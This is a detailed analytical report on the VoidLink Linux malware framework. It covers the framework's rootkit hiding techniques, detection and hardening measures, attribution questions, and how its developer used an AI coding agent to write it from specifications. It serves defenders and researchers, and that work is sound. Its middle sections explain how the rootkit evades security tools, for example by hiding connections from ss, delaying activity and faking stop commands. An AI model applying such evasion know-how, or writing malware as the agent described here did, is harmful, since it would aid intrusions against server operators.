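One rootkit intercepts calls to the standard library. Linux lets users load an extra library ahead of the standard one, and the rootkit uses this feature to supply its own listing functions, which get the real answer from the kernel and leave out the implant. Elastic Security Labs' *Hooked on Linux* traces the development of Linux rootkits from this method to kernel modules and eBPF. Library rootkits are easier to install than kernel ones, but Elastic describes them as more limited and easy to disrupt with a restart or a reset of the settings.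 They also can't hide the implant from a tool that doesn't use the library. VoidLink's own plugins make their requests directly to the kernel, which helps them avoid security software that watches library calls.

A kernel module works at a lower level. Once loaded, it has the same control over the machine as the rest of the kernel, so it can change what the kernel returns to every tool. It is also riskier for the intruder, because a bug in a module can crash the whole server and lead an administrator to investigate.

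eBPF programs have fewer powers. The kernel lets them use only a fixed set of functions, so a mistake is less likely to crash the machine. Check Point Research says that VoidLink uses eBPF to hide on newer, more restricted systems without needing a traditional kernel module.

VoidLink's choice of hiding method depends on the kernel version. Old kernels lack the eBPF features that VoidLink needs. Newer kernels are harder for malicious modules to exploit. Linux 5.7, for instance, removed modules' access to a function that rootkits had used to find other parts of the kernel. VoidLink can work around that change, but a method that works on one kernel may still fail on another.

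The published analyses disagree about the version cutoffs VoidLink uses. Downing, writing for Ontinue, gives the same numbers as Check Point Research, but Sysdig gives different ones.

| Linux kernel | Check Point Research and Downing | Sysdig |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.0 | Library interception | Kernel module |
| 4.x | Kernel module | Kernel module |
| 5.0 to 5.4 | Kernel module | Kernel module and eBPF together |
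| 5.5 and later 5.x versions | eBPF, if the system supports it | Kernel module and eBPF together |
| 6.0 and later | eBPF, if the system supports it | eBPF |

Downing's agreement with Check Point adds little evidence, since Downing examined a file on Check Point's list. The malware was changing daily, so Sysdig may have examined a different build. Elastic's files include a kernel module for version 3.10, where Check Point's rule would select library interception, so defenders shouldn't rule out any type of rootkit from the kernel version alone.

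### Building a rootkit for each victim

A kernel module normally works only on the kernel it was built for. Ordinary programs communicate with the kernel through a stable set of requests, so the same program can run on many versions of Linux. A module uses the kernel's internal data directly, and the layout of that data changes between versions and sometimes between two builds of the same version. A module built for a different layout could read the wrong memory and crash the server. To prevent this, every module has a label with details such as the kernel version and processor type, and Linux normally won't load a module whose label doesn't match.

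An attacker who wants to infect many different servers therefore needs many different modules. VoidLink builds them on demand. The implant sends the victim's kernel version to the C2 server, which compiles a matching rootkit and sends it back. Sysdig compares this with four older approaches.

| Malware | How it gets a rootkit that fits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drovorub | Carries one ready-made module | Fits few kernels |
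| Krasue | Carries seven ready-made rootkits | Fits only the kernels its makers prepared for |
| Diamorphine | Compiles the module on the victim's machine | Needs programming tools there |
| BPFDoor | Uses eBPF and no kernel module | Can do only what eBPF allows |
| VoidLink | Has the attacker's server compile it | None, according to Sysdig |

Building the rootkit on the server keeps the implant small and requires no programming tools on the victim's machine. The attacker can improve the rootkit without replacing the implant. Each copy can also be slightly different, so a fingerprint of one copy may not identify the next.

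Sysdig goes too far in claiming that compiling modules on the server supports "unlimited" kernels. The server needs technical details of the victim's kernel to compile a module for it, and it may not have them if the company uses a custom kernel. If the module's code relies on something the kernel's developers have since removed, compiling it again won't help, and the malware's author has to change the code.

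XorDdos, Linux malware that takes over machines to flood websites with traffic, used a server to compile rootkits for its victims before VoidLink did, though Sysdig also calls VoidLink the first documented case. TechCentral.ie's *DDoS malware for Linux bundles sophisticated custom rootkit* (2015) reported the security company FireEye's finding that XorDdos used a kernel rootkit "custom built for each infection". According to SecurityWeek's *DDoS Malware for Linux Distributed via SSH Brute Force Attacks*, the attackers copied kernel headers, the files that describe a kernel's internals to programmers, from each victim and compiled the malware on their own systems.

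Microsoft (2022) later described XorDdos's process in more detail. An installation script checks whether the attacker's server already has a rootkit for the victim's kernel. If not, the script uploads the kernel headers, and the server builds a new rootkit and keeps it for future victims. Sending the headers also lets the server handle unusual kernels. VoidLink uses the same basic idea with modest changes. Its running implant makes the request instead of an installation script, and its server can send back an eBPF program as well as a kernel module.

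Sysdig found a larger version of VoidLink that could still do this if its server were unavailable, because it carries the rootkit's source code and some ready-made copies. It first tries to compile the code on the victim's machine and uses a ready-made copy if that fails. This is close to the older approaches in the table.

### Four generations and two views of the network

In its March 2026 study, Elastic Security Labs identified at least four generations of the rootkit, for systems from CentOS 7, a version of Linux with a very old kernel, to Ubuntu 22.04. The files Elastic examined also contain traces of AI-written code.

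The earliest generation of the rootkit targets CentOS 7. It changes the table that the kernel uses to direct each request from a program to the right function, so requests for a list of files or processes go through the rootkit first. This technique is old, and later kernels protect the table better. For kernel 5.x, the developer switched to a tracing feature that programmers normally use to study the kernel's performance. The rootkit also began to filter several files that contain information about the kernel, including the list of loaded modules.

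Elastic considers the third generation ready for production. An operator can now tell it what to hide as it loads instead of afterwards, when the implant might already be visible. It also now uses eBPF, rather than the kernel module, to hide network connections from a tool called ss.

Linux administrators commonly list network connections with netstat or ss, which get their information from the kernel in different ways. Netstat reads a text file that the kernel produces on request, with one line for each connection. VoidLink's kernel module removes the line for the connection it wants to hide. This doesn't affect ss, which sends the kernel a request and receives a chain of records instead of reading the file.

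The developer first tried to hide connections from ss by using the kernel module to make the kernel fail to produce certain records. Elastic thinks this made the kernel unstable, probably because it disrupted the rest of the reply. The files contain about ten successive attempts to solve the problem with eBPF. In the version that worked, the eBPF program waits until the kernel has written its reply into ss's memory, then edits the reply before ss reads it. Datadog Security Labs' *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits* (2026) explains that ss skips the hidden record and continues with the next one without detecting an error.

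Elastic has rarely seen real malware combine kernel modules and eBPF like this. The developer seems to have used both because the module handles the jobs that need deep access to the kernel, while eBPF handles one delicate job that the module did badly. The developer also tried hiding processes with eBPF, but the production version uses the module for that.

The newest generation of the rootkit is called "Ultimate Stealth v5" in its source code. It does almost nothing for the first few seconds after loading, so a security product that examines modules only as they load may not detect it. It can also discard an administrator's command to stop the implant, so that the command appears to succeed but the implant keeps running.

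This version regularly looks for programs that analysts use to study a running system, but the published code only records that it has found one. The CentOS 7 version can also stop hiding things or destroy itself, which is another reason to copy an infected server before examining it.

### The traces

Hiding requires changes to the system, and defenders can look for those changes. Several of the clues also have innocent explanations.

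| What VoidLink does | What a defender can look for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs programs only from memory | A running program with no file on disk | Some legitimate software does this |
| Intercepts library calls | A change to the settings that make a library load first | Programmers use the same feature |
| Adds a kernel module | An unexpected module loading | The intruder may erase the record |
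| Adds an eBPF program | An unexpected eBPF program loading | Security products load them too |
| Hides network connections | Two tools that disagree | Both tools may give the same wrong answer |
| Receives orders in pings | Pings that get no reply | Many networks block replies anyway |

The loader is one of the easier parts to notice. It gives itself the name of a kernel worker, a background task that belongs to the kernel. Real kernel workers have no program file, so a process that has both such a name and a program file looks suspicious. Sysdig says the standard rules for Falco, a free monitoring tool, already include one that detects programs running only from memory. Administrators can exempt legitimate software that does this.

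The kernel module is disguised as a driver for AMD memory encryption. Many cloud servers have AMD processors, so few administrators would question it, but it would make no sense on a server with an Intel processor. The module also removes itself from the standard list of loaded modules. Elastic suggests comparing that list with another one that the kernel keeps, where some versions of the rootkit still appear. But the source code that Sysdig examined removes the module from both, so matching lists don't prove that the server is clean.

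A record of the module loading is better evidence. The newest version's few seconds of inactivity might fool a scanner that studies a module's behaviour, but the kernel has still loaded a module. A production server should rarely load modules outside planned updates. Since VoidLink has plugins for editing logs, the record is much more useful if the server immediately sends a copy to another machine.

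Datadog argues that the best time to catch an eBPF rootkit is before it runs. The kernel checks every eBPF program as it loads, and security software can then see which functions the program calls. VoidLink's connection hiding needs a function that writes into another program's memory, which Datadog says has almost no legitimate use in production. A monitor can raise an alarm as soon as a program that calls this function is loaded. The kernel also logs a warning when someone attaches such a program, according to eBPF Docs' *bpf_probe_write_user*.

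Looking for eBPF programs after they load is less reliable. Synacktiv's *LinkPro* describes another eBPF rootkit, discovered in a company's Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. Datadog found that LinkPro hides its own programs from the tool that lists them. Elastic recommends the same tool for finding VoidLink, and it is worth trying, but an empty result doesn't rule out an infection. Datadog's own method assumes that the kernel is still trustworthy when the eBPF program loads, but with VoidLink, a malicious kernel module might already be running by then.

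Defenders can look for VoidLink without knowing how its rootkit works by comparing different views of the same system. They can compare the connections shown by netstat with those shown by ss, or the processes listed by ps with those in /proc. VoidLink's module and eBPF program use separate lists of what to hide, so the views will differ if an operator updates only one list. Small differences can also appear on a clean system, because programs start and stop between checks.

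If both lists are correct, though, netstat and ss will leave out the same connection, so comparing them won't reveal it. The defender then needs a view that the rootkit can't change. Elastic recommends checking from a trusted system, for example by starting the machine from a separate disk. Network records from outside the server can also help. If they show regular traffic to an address that the server doesn't list, something on the server is hiding the connection.

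Security companies have also published signatures that match known VoidLink files or traffic, including several from Cisco Talos for its own detection tools. Signatures are easy to use, but an attacker who compiles a new rootkit for each victim can evade the ones that look for exact copies. Rules based on behaviour should stay useful for longer. Most of the 16 rules in Splunk's *VoidLink Cloud-Native Linux Malware* look for general behaviour, such as new scheduled jobs and changes to library loading. Two of the rules are for Windows, although Splunk describes VoidLink as Linux malware, so the collection seems to consist largely of existing rules rather than ones written for VoidLink.

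### Keeping the rootkit out of the kernel

The most direct protection against VoidLink's kernel module is enforced module signing, which makes the kernel load only modules signed with a key the system trusts. VoidLink's server can build a module that fits the victim's kernel, but it can't produce a valid signature without a trusted key.

Secure Boot applies a similar check when the computer starts, to make sure the kernel is genuine. But as Cloudflare points out, the kernel can load modules at any time after startup, so it has to check those too.

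Kernel lockdown, which Linux has included since version 5.4, adds protection by restricting even the administrator account. On most servers that account can change almost anything, including the kernel, so an intruder who takes it over can too. According to Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lockdown generally allows only kernel modules with valid signatures and limits the use of eBPF and some tracing features. On many types of computer, it turns on automatically when the machine starts with Secure Boot.

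The Linux developer Matthew Garrett describes two levels of lockdown on his blog, mjg59. The integrity level prevents changes to the running kernel. The confidentiality level also stops the administrator account from reading secrets in the kernel's memory, which could interfere with some monitoring tools.

Lockdown's integrity level is enough to block the way VoidLink hides connections from ss. Borkmann (2021), in *bpf*, made the function that writes into other programs' memory subject to lockdown. Some older kernels may have lockdown but lack this change, so the kernel version matters. On an up-to-date server with lockdown and enforced signing, both parts of VoidLink's mixed rootkit should fail unless the intruder has a trusted key or finds a kernel flaw.

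Elastic recommends a setting that it says disables eBPF, but the setting only restricts users without special rights. It would help less against VoidLink than Elastic's other recommendations, because an intruder who can install VoidLink's kernel rootkit already has those rights. The setting is still sensible against other attacks.

Defenders may also be able to stop the rootkit by restricting containers. A program in an ordinary container can't load kernel modules, so an intruder there first has to escape or find a container with unusually broad rights. Sysdig recommends forbidding containers with such rights and restricting access to Docker's controls. Containers on a machine share its kernel, so a rootkit there could hide malware in all of them.

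None of these measures stops the implant from running or stealing passwords. A locked-down kernel may do no more than force VoidLink to hide through library interception, its weakest method, but that would make an intrusion easier to find. Sysdig advises companies that find VoidLink to replace every credential it might have reached, including login keys, cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens, because the intruder can use stolen copies from another computer even after the malware is removed.

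## Is VoidLink a finished weapon or a prototype?

In January 2026 VoidLink was a working framework that its developer was still building, and intruders had probably already used an earlier version against real companies. Analysts agree on most of the facts but label them differently. Check Point Research called VoidLink "far more advanced than typical Linux malware", but described its samples as work in progress. Downing, writing for Ontinue, said it was not a proof of concept, a program built only to show that an idea works. A day later, Cisco Talos's *New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns* (Boyd, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) called it a "near-production-ready proof of concept" and also "defense contractor grade".

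The second phrase refers mainly to the log of users' actions and the three types of account, which are weak evidence of how reliable or well hidden the malware is. Cisco Talos based the first phrase on Check Point's timeline, in which the project was only about two months old. It also noted that most frameworks support Windows and macOS early on, while VoidLink appeared to have implants only for Linux. But Talos also reported that intruders had been using VoidLink for months, which is hard to reconcile with "proof of concept".

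Downing rejected the term because VoidLink had a real C2 server behind it. Talos later applied a similar test to another attack framework. Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, found a live server for that framework and concluded, with moderate confidence, that it was "not merely a proof of concept". VoidLink would have passed this test in December 2025, when Rath was downloading new builds from its server. But a developer also needs a server for testing, so a live one doesn't show that there are victims.

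### How good is it?

By 13 January, Check Point Research judged most of the components in the latest samples to be nearly complete. The C2 server worked and was connected to the control page. The researchers also praised the core of the implant, which keeps the program stable while other parts are added or removed.

Sysdig went further and saw signs of "a mature development effort with operational experience", citing practical precautions such as downloads that can resume after an interruption, several ways to install the rootkit and a spare control channel. People often add these after something has gone wrong in a real operation. But Sysdig published this before Check Point revealed the planning files. If Check Point's chronology is right, the effort Sysdig called mature was less than two months old. A coding agent could also have suggested many of these precautions, so they are weaker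 evidence of experience than they would once have been.

None of the main analyses reports how often the rootkit crashes a server, or how many of the security products on VoidLink's list fail to detect it. The praise is based mostly on reading the code and studying its design. Good design makes software more likely to be reliable, but kernel malware can look well made and still fail on an unfamiliar machine.

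### The known defects

The analysts who praised VoidLink also found several faults in it. The table starts with the ones that seem most likely to matter during an intrusion.

| Defect | Effect in use | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The implant doesn't request the temporary credentials of AWS roles | It misses valuable credentials on many well-run servers | A new plugin |
| The only general plugin for gaining higher privileges doesn't work | An intruder with a limited account needs another way to become administrator | A working exploit for a newer flaw |
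| The timing settings seem to contradict their labels | The implant may not become quieter when it finds security software | The operator can change the settings |
| Peer-to-peer networking is unfinished | Infected machines can't yet form a hidden network | More development, or the existing tunnelling plugins |
| Debugging text remains in the implant | Analysts can understand a captured copy faster | A cleaner build |
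| Two control channels number their commands differently | A careless operator could hide the wrong thing | Consistent numbering |
| Some plugins are only tests | None | Deletion |

The gap Downing found in VoidLink's handling of AWS credentials is a notable weakness in malware designed for the cloud. On a server that stores no permanent AWS keys, an operator would need another tool or have to settle for other credentials, such as SSH keys.

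The broken privilege plugin targets Dirty Pipe, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary user become administrator. Check Point Research noted that the copy it examined was a Mac build with unused code and wouldn't work. Without a working plugin, an intruder who gets in through a web application may lack the administrator rights that VoidLink's kernel rootkits need. Even a working copy would have been of little use on an up-to-date server, since Linux's developers fixed the flaw in 2022. The plugin's inclusion suggests that the developer hadn't tried everything in the collection.

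The timing problem could make VoidLink easier to catch. By Sysdig's figures, the basic wait between messages in the cautious mode, which the developer named "paranoid", is about a quarter of the wait in the normal mode. If the program enforces the supposed maximum for the normal mode, the two modes start from almost the same wait. Otherwise, VoidLink contacts its server more often on the machines where someone is most likely to notice. An experienced operator would probably test the settings before relying on them, but a beginner might trust the mode's name.

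Cisco Talos listed peer-to-peer networking among VoidLink's capabilities without calling it unfinished, so it may have examined a different version from Check Point's. An intruder can manage without the feature, because VoidLink also has two plugins that carry traffic through an infected machine. The intruder has to set up each route by hand, which takes more work than an automatic network but can achieve much the same result.

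Downing considered the implant fully functional despite mistakes in its debugging messages, which describe its start-up in numbered phases but skip phase 7 and use phase 5 for two different functions. The gap in the numbering doesn't mean that a function is missing. The leftover debugging material mainly harms the attacker by giving away information about the malware. One build that Sysdig studied still had its debug symbols, was more than four times the size of the standard implant and revealed how the developer had organised and named its parts.

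VoidLink's rootkit takes commands both from the implant on the same machine and from pings sent over the internet, but the two channels number their commands differently. Sysdig found that the number for hiding a process in one channel hides a network port in the other, and thinks the developer's code for the two channels evolved separately. Each channel works if the sender uses that channel's numbers, so someone using the standard tools may never notice. An operator who wrote their own tool and mixed up the numbers could leave a process visible while believing it was hidden.

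None of VoidLink's known defects prevents it from doing the basic work of an intrusion. A software company would probably not release a product in this state, but an intruder can use an unfinished tool by avoiding the parts that fail.

### The intrusions reported by Talos

Check Point had seen no infections by 13 January. Four weeks later, Cisco Talos reported that a group it had named UAT-9921 was using VoidLink. Talos knew of several victims from September 2025 to January 2026, most of them in technology and some in financial services.

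According to Talos, the group gets in with credentials it already has or by exploiting flaws in how Java programs unpack data they receive. Such flaws can let an attacker run code on a server by sending it malicious data. Talos names one affected product, Apache Dubbo, which companies use to connect the parts of large applications. The group then installs the implant and turns some of the captured machines into VoidLink C2 servers, so it can run the operation from other people's computers. It also uses the machines to scan for new targets inside and outside the victim's network, partly with a free tool called Fscan.

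If this account is right, VoidLink already worked well enough for intruders to keep using it for months, though Talos was more certain of some parts of the account than others.

| Finding | How certain Talos was |
|---|---|
| The group gets in with existing credentials or Java flaws | High confidence |
| The group has been active since at least 2019 | Medium confidence |
| The group may also have used malicious documents | Some indications, but no samples |
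| The group chose its victims for a specific reason | Talos saw no sign of this |
| The activity was authorised testing | Talos could not rule it out |

The 2019 date refers to the group, not to VoidLink, which Talos considers a recent addition to the group's tools. Talos doesn't say how many victims there were or how it recognised VoidLink in the earliest cases, so outsiders can't check much of its account.

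Check Point has neither confirmed nor denied that VoidLink was in use in September 2025 or that the group has been active since 2019. Drimel told The Hacker News (2026) that his team had seen no evidence of either, but that the company couldn't verify activity outside its own data. Check Point had learned about VoidLink mainly from samples and the developer's server, so it could easily have missed intrusions that another security company saw.

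The September cases also conflict with Check Point's late-November start for the project. Talos thinks those victims had version 1.0, while the planning files describe version 2.0. The file that Rath found in December was labeled version 3.0. The earliest intrusions are therefore evidence that some form of VoidLink worked in practice, but they don't show how well the later version, with its 37 plugins, works. Talos doesn't specify which version the group was using by January.

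### Criminals, spies or testers

The group's scans outside its victims' networks support Talos's view that the group had no specific targets. Scanning inside a network is weaker evidence, because an intruder who had chosen the company carefully would also want to find its other machines. The group could also have first broken into whatever it could, then kept the access that looked valuable.

The group's use of exploits and existing credentials is consistent with authorised testing, since professional testers use both. The several victims over five months could be clients of one testing company. But testers normally have permission to attack only their client's systems, and scanning other networks from a client's server could get them into legal trouble. The group's scans of outside networks make a real attack somewhat more likely. The victims could settle the question by saying whether they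 had ordered a test, but Talos doesn't report asking them.

No one has shown what the group wanted. Talos doesn't describe stolen customer records, ransom demands or damage to the victims' systems. VoidLink has many tools for long-term spying, but without evidence of what the intruders took, no one can confirm that spying was their goal.

### Elastic's signs of use

Elastic Security Labs believes its collection of rootkit files also shows use against real targets. The examples in one control script contain two real addresses on Alibaba's cloud. Another script, which loads the rootkit when a machine starts, looks for implants running only from memory and hides them. The collection also has modules compiled for particular kernels, and the code for CentOS 7 can find kernel functions even when a compiler has changed their names. Elastic thinks the developer ran into these renamed functions during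 real deployments.

The two addresses are weaker evidence than Elastic suggests. Sysdig and Downing identified one as VoidLink's C2 server, and Elastic's list of technical clues labels both as operator addresses. The developer may have tested the rootkit on their own machines and left the addresses in the examples.

The start-up script could also come from a test machine. It loads the module from a folder named for the kernel version in the administrator's home directory, and it creates a log file with VoidLink's initials in the name. A careful intruder would avoid leaving such obvious clues on a victim's server. The developer could also have run into the problem of renamed functions without attacking anybody, since Elastic says that anyone who has written modules for CentOS 7 will know it.

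One feature fits regular use by several people a little better. A version of the control script can search for a rootkit after someone has changed the code that the rootkit requires in commands. Elastic describes this as a way to regain control after "a previous operator" changed the code, but it would also help a developer who had forgotten which code they set on a test machine. Elastic's files are good evidence of repeated testing and of plans for real use, but they add little to Talos's evidence of victims.

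### A possible Windows version

Talos reported "clear indications" that someone had compiled the main implant for Windows, but it couldn't obtain a copy. This version could apparently load plugins through DLL sideloading, in which a legitimate program loads a malicious library in place of the one it expects. In the same report, Talos said that VoidLink doesn't currently support Windows or macOS. Both statements could be true if the developer was experimenting with a Windows version that wasn't ready for operators.

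Sysdig points out that Zig makes it fairly easy to compile a program for different operating systems, so a Windows version is plausible. The core of the implant might need only modest changes, but the Linux rootkits would not work on Windows and the developer would have to replace many of the plugins. The Mac build of the Dirty Pipe plugin shows that a file compiled for another system may be no more than a mistake. No company appears to have published a Windows sample since.

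### Are the developer and the operators the same people?

Nobody has established how UAT-9921 is connected to VoidLink's developer. The main evidence for a close connection is that the group's operators have the source code of VoidLink's kernel modules, along with tools that control the implant without the C2 server. Talos concluded that they had inside knowledge of how the implants communicate. The operators might include the developer, work with the developer or have bought the code.

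The operators could also have obtained some of the code without knowing the developer. Sysdig found the rootkit's source code inside one version of VoidLink, and a control script packed into the malware. Anyone with the right files could extract these. The developer's server was also open to visitors for a time, and Elastic somehow acquired a collection of the source code. None of this would explain how a group got the code in September if the project began in late November, but Talos doesn't say when the operators had it.

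Talos saw no use of AI tools in the group's intrusions, while the developer relied heavily on an AI agent. They may have been different people, or the same person might well have used an agent to write software but preferred to work by hand inside a victim's network. Talos thought several teams had developed VoidLink but couldn't tell how separate those teams were from the operators. If Talos took the teams from the planning files, they may be the three that Check Point Research believes an AI model invented.

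### Since March 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a new VoidLink intrusion between March and early December 2026. Elastic's signature for the rootkit is dated 12 March, and the company promised to watch for further use. In May, the *UAT-9921* entry in Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, listed only two reports on the group, both from February.

The catalogue's short description also makes the group sound better understood than it is. Malpedia calls UAT-9921 "China-nexus", though Talos said only that the group knew Chinese. Malpedia also lists internet-connected devices and critical infrastructure among the Linux systems VoidLink targets. Talos mentioned both to show how widely people use Linux and didn't report any victims of either kind.

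The lack of new sightings might mean the operators gave up on VoidLink after the publicity. They might equally have changed it enough that the published signatures no longer match, which would be easier if they have the source code. And some victims may not have found it yet, since VoidLink's developer designed it to stay hidden for months.

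## How did the developer build VoidLink with an AI agent?

The VoidLink developer seems to have asked the agent for a plan before asking for any code. The agent then wrote the program in short stages, following detailed instructions that an AI model had also drafted. Check Point Research describes this as spec-driven development, a method programmers were already using for ordinary software. A spec, or specification, is a written description of what a program should do.

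*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) defines a spec as structured text in ordinary language that describes how software should behave and guides a coding agent. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found that people used the term loosely, sometimes for little more than a detailed prompt. Some programmers discard the spec once the code works, others keep it up to date, and a few want to edit only the spec, never the code.

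*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that software engineers have recommended writing specifications first for about five decades. Most projects skipped this step because specifications took a long time to write and soon went out of date. An agent can draft one in minutes and then work from it directly. Agarwal and colleagues found spec files in more than 73,000 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, though a single automated account had created nearly 14,000 of those projects. Almost all of the files had been added since the start of 2025.

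### A note-taking app in three sprints

Suppose a programmer wants a notes app for phones and laptops. They first tell the agent that users should be able to write notes, search them and see the same notes on both devices. They also say what to leave out, such as sharing notes with other people. The agent proposes an architecture, which divides the program into one part that stores the notes, another that searches them and a third that copies them between devices.

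The agent then drafts a plan with three sprints, which are short blocks of work that each end with something the programmer can run and test. The first sprint lets the app save notes on one device, the second adds search, and the third adds copying. The agent also writes down coding rules, such as that every part must report errors in the same way, so that code from the last sprint will fit code from the first.

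Each sprint has acceptance tests, which define when the work is finished. For example, a test might require that a saved note still be there, with the same text, after the user closes and reopens the app. The agent writes the code, runs the tests and corrects the code until the tests pass. The programmer then tries the app and saves the working version in Git.

In the third sprint, the new code for copying notes breaks the search. The programmer can return to the version saved after the second sprint, which is much easier than looking for the fault among hundreds of changes. They also realise the plan didn't cover what happens when someone edits the same note on both devices. They add a rule that the app must keep both versions, and the agent tries again.

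Check Point Research compares this way of working to a very fast software team in which the human is the product owner, the person who decides what the team builds and whether the result is good enough.

### Do specifications keep an agent on course?

When a programmer gives an agent one request at a time, the decisions end up scattered across a long chat that the agent may not be able to access in a new session. Recording the decisions in files solves this problem because the agent can reread them before each task. Writing them down also helps reveal what hasn't been decided. For example, if nobody has decided what should happen when a note in a notes app is edited on two devices, a model will often pick an answer without asking, and later code will depend on that guess.

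Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested how much the content of a specification matters. They had 72 people write small programs with ChatGPT, such as one that suggests free times for a meeting. One group could prompt the model freely. Another first had to fill in a basic template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and acceptance criteria. The last group also had to list things that must always be true, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and rules for choosing between valid answers.

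The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Compared with free prompting, the basic template reduced failures by only 8.7%, and the fuller one by 47.2%. Organizing a document under headings apparently helps little unless the document also specifies how to handle edge cases. The experiment used an older model and tasks that took less than an hour, so the results may not apply to an agent working on a large project for days.

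The evidence on tests is mixed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that agents which spent more of their steps checking their code tended to succeed more often, although strong models could do well with less checking. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that encouraging some models to write new tests and discouraging others made no significant difference to how many problems the agents solved. But those agents were repairing existing projects and could still run the tests already there. A new project starts with few tests or none, so its acceptance tests probably matter more.

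Specifications don't guarantee that agents will follow instructions either. Böckeler often saw agents ignore them, and one agent mistook notes about existing code for a request to write that code again. Most of the programmers Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought specs had made their agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. Working from specifications probably helped the VoidLink developer, but nobody can say how much.

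### A short design and a small codebase

Check Point's reconstruction begins with a Chinese-language document that TRAE generated from the developer's early instructions. The document refers to a text file about the architecture of a C2 system. That file probably contained the developer's first design ideas. The document also mentions existing code, and the researchers think the developer gave the agent a minimal codebase that the agent later rewrote completely.

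Before having the agent write any code, the developer asked it for a summary of the architecture and a technical roadmap for turning the idea into a working framework. In the note-taking example, this would be like giving the agent a page of ideas and a rough app with one working screen, then asking how to turn them into a finished product.

The origin of the small codebase is unclear. The developer might have written it, taken it from an open-source project or had a model generate it earlier. The amount of human work done before the first dated plan depends on which of these happened.

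TRAE SOLO suited this approach. In *SOLO is All You Need*, TRAE's announcement of the mode, Shen explains that SOLO responds to a request by writing a specification, studying the existing project and then making the changes. According to TRAE's changelog, a later version added an agent for complex projects, SOLO Coder, which has a Plan mode and a list that tracks completed tasks. In March, Check Point Research described the VoidLink developer's way of working as "disciplined". Some of that discipline may have come from the tool, which encouraged users to plan first.

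The timing also fits, because TRAE's staff announced on Product Hunt, a software launch site, that SOLO would open to everyone on 12 November 2025, 15 days before the date on the earliest VoidLink plan. Some paying customers had access earlier, so the developer may have had more time to practise with it. Nothing suggests that VoidLink depended on a feature that only TRAE offered, and Check Point, which later repeated part of the work, thinks other agent tools would have worked as well.

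### The planning files

The leaked planning documents were written in Markdown, a plain-text format that both people and models can read easily. The earliest, dated 27 November 2025, set out a 20-week schedule of sprints and referred to further files that would describe each sprint in detail. The work apparently went much faster than scheduled.

Check Point Research found 11 types of folder. The table gives an equivalent for each from the note-taking app.

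| Folder | What the files covered | Equivalent for the note-taking app |
|---|---|---|
| Development plans | Sprint schedules, tasks and progress | Search comes in the second sprint |
| Design documents | The architecture and its parts | Storage and search are separate |
| Standards | Coding rules and good practice | All parts report errors in the same way |
| Technical solutions | Ways to build particular features | How search handles spelling mistakes |
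| Technical research | Background studies and experiments | A comparison of ways to store notes |
| Protocols | Message formats and command numbers | The form in which the phone sends a note |
| Progress reports | Weekly and milestone updates | Search works, copying has not begun |
| Test reports | Results of tests | Two notes failed to save |
| Problem analysis | Faults and their repairs | Why those notes failed |
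| Analysis reports | Reviews of the design and features | Whether the app does what the plan promised |
| Deployment guides | Instructions for installing the system | How to put the app on a phone |

Many of these files would have been useful to the agent as well as the developer. Even with only one developer, the agent could use a progress report in a new session to find out what earlier sessions had finished. A record of a fixed bug might stop it from repeating the mistake. The coding rules were especially influential, since the recovered source code follows them closely.

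The amount of text is weak evidence of how much the developer wrote. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification. Half were about 120 words or shorter, and one was just "you can write the spec". Another student asked for a spec for every part of a finance app in 66 words. The VoidLink developer could have gotten hundreds of pages in much the same way, though a short request leaves many of the decisions to the model.

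### Three teams, one developer

The plan called its three fictional teams Core, Arsenal and Backend. Their programming languages suggest that Core was responsible for the implant (Zig), Arsenal for the plugins (C) and Backend for the C2 server (Go). Rath told Cybersecurity Today that the agent was "simulating these teams" as it worked through the documents.

The teams could still have been useful for dividing the program. An agent writing a plugin needs to know which functions the implant provides, but it doesn't need the code for the control page. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Böckeler found that they overlook instructions even when everything fits. Giving each imaginary team its own tasks, language and rules would have kept irrelevant material out of the text the agent had to process.

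SOLO Coder can also pass specialised tasks to other agents, and TRAE can run several tasks at once, so the three teams might have been three agents working in parallel. But Check Point describes only one agent, and the developer could have had it play each team's role in turn.

It's also possible that the developer never asked for teams. Companies usually plan large software projects around teams and weekly schedules, and a model trained on such plans may copy their form when asked for a professional roadmap. In that case, the teams would reflect the model's training more than the developer's intentions.

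Dividing a program into parts creates extra work, because the parts have to interpret one another's messages correctly. The protocol files included a register of command numbers, which should have helped with this, but Sysdig found that two of the rootkit's control channels use different numbers for the same commands. The register may not have covered the rootkit, or the agent may not have followed it. Apparently nobody caught the mismatch, though a person checking how the parts worked together could have.

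### Who did what

According to Check Point, the developer chose the goals and requirements, tested the results, joined the parts together and corrected the specifications, while the agent wrote nearly all the code. But the specifications also came largely from a model, and Check Point told its customers that AI had helped guide the testing.

| Task | Developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Chose what VoidLink should do | Expanded the ideas into detailed specifications |
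| Plan | Asked for it and could change it | Drafted the schedule, teams and rules |
| Code | Supplied a small starting codebase | Wrote almost everything |
| Testing | Judged whether the results were good enough | Probably wrote and ran many of the tests |
| Integration and correction | Found problems and refined the instructions | Changed the code |

This division of work between the developer and the agent is partly an inference. Check Point's fullest description of the developer's role comes from its own attempt to repeat the work, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of what the developer did each day. The leaked files also can't show how often the developer rejected the agent's suggestions.

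The developer probably didn't read all the code closely. If the agent really produced 88,000 lines in a week, a careful reviewer would have had to read more than 12,000 lines a day. Legitimate programmers often rely on tests instead. Nearly all the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed checked their software mainly with tests that agents had written, and only some also reviewed the code by hand. Many found it hard to be sure the result was right.

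Rath thinks the developer needed expertise to choose the features, even with a model writing the specifications. Drimel pointed out that the plan also had specific checks for each stage. A model could suggest the features and the checks, but someone without experience of Linux malware would find it hard to tell a good suggestion from a plausible bad one.

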